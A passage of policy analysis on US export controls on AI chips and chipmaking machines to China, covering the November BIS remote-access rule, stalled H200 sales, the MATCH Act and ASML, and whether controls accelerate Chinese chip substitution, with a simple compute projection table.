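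The November rule largely closes a legal gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 16,000 units, so the threshold is

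12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

or about 200 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. That is far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Epoch AI's figures for China leave out rented capacity, so they will not show how much compute Chinese companies lose.

Another part of the rule is aimed at purchases like Sophgo's. Fabs and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to do so. Allies bear some of the cost. The Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes concern that the change will hurt Samsung's contract manufacturing and Korean packaging firms. In June, Washington had already issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Lawyers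 considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

Beijing has become as much of an obstacle as Washington to sales of Nvidia's H200 in China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, subject to a 25 percent tariff. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output in computing power. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to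 China in the quarter to 25 October, then said it had stopped shipping them.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make allies adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment or face American controls on their own equipment. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would also end repairs, software updates and training for machines already in China, and puts China's share of ASML's 2026 revenue at about 20 percent. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk.

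The Dutch government formally rejected the proposed US MATCH Act in November, citing its sovereignty and the harm to ASML (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner also has serious concerns, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding a group of chip-sale restrictions to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

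### Chip controls work sooner, machine controls last longer

A company can use an imported AI chip within weeks or months. An imported lithography machine adds no compute until a fab has installed it, tuned its process and made the chips, but it then prints wafers for many years. Export controls on chips therefore reduce a lagging country's compute in the near term, while controls on machines slow the growth of its own chip production.

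Suppose Huawei's output grows by 50 percent a year from 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The table compares this with two ways of relaxing the controls. In one, China also imports a million H100-equivalents a year. In the other, it imports no chips, but better machines let Huawei double its output every year, which would bring it to about the level of Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents added each year.

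| Year | Huawei grows 50% a year | The same, plus imported chips | Better machines, output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2028 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2029 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 2030 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 14.1 |
| Total | 10.7 | 14.7 | 26.4 |

By the end of 2028, imported chips and better machines have each added about 5.3 million. After that, the machines add far more. In reality the machines would take longer to help, because a new production line needs more than a year to deliver chips and Huawei would also need more memory. The controls on chips matter most if AI settles the contest by 2028, while the controls on machines matter most if it lasts into the 2030s.

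Restrictions on HBM take effect almost as quickly as those on chips, because Huawei can't finish most of its best processors without the memory. A ban on servicing chipmaking machines would also work faster than a ban on selling new ones. If SMIC's machines ran 60 percent of the time instead of 90, they would print a third fewer wafers. SMIC could reduce the loss by taking parts from some of the DUV machines already in China.

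The two kinds of control also need different amounts of cooperation from allies. Washington can stop Nvidia's sales on its own authority. To stop sales of lithography machines, it needs the Dutch government's cooperation, or has to override that government and risk losing its help with later controls.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese companies a protected market and a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that giving up the Chinese market does the United States a disservice, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia would have profited from those sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to write software for Huawei's, which makes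 Huawei's next chip more attractive.

There is some evidence for this. In the three years after the controls began, Chinese firms more than tripled their share of equipment sales to Chinese fabs. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* describes Chinese chip designers responding to the November rule by finding suppliers at home and developing key technology themselves. Industry insiders told Yicai that the rule could disrupt AI chip supply in the short term.

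But China wanted to replace foreign chips well before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. More recently, when the United States allowed H200 sales, China restricted the imports even though its companies needed more compute, which is evidence that substitution doesn't depend on American controls. Critics of the controls can reply that China had already learned from years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. If so, relaxing the controls now would not undo the effect.

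China has also been slowest to replace foreign technology in the areas that matter most. Its toolmakers have done far better in etching and deposition than in lithography, and most of Huawei's chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still use foreign memory.

Even if chip controls speed up Chinese production, they can leave China with less compute for years. Suppose they deny China a million H100-equivalents a year but raise the growth of Huawei's output from 50 to 60 percent, starting from the 2026 figure. China would then have less compute than with imports until about the end of 2031. If the controls raised growth to 80 percent, the extra production would make up for the missing imports during 2029.

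Export controls on chipmaking machines slow growth by keeping SMIC from buying the best equipment, but they also speed it by guaranteeing customers to Chinese toolmakers. The guaranteed customers may come to matter more in etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are already good enough for many steps. For EUV, the lost access will probably matter more until well into the 2030s, because China has no EUV machine of its own to sell.
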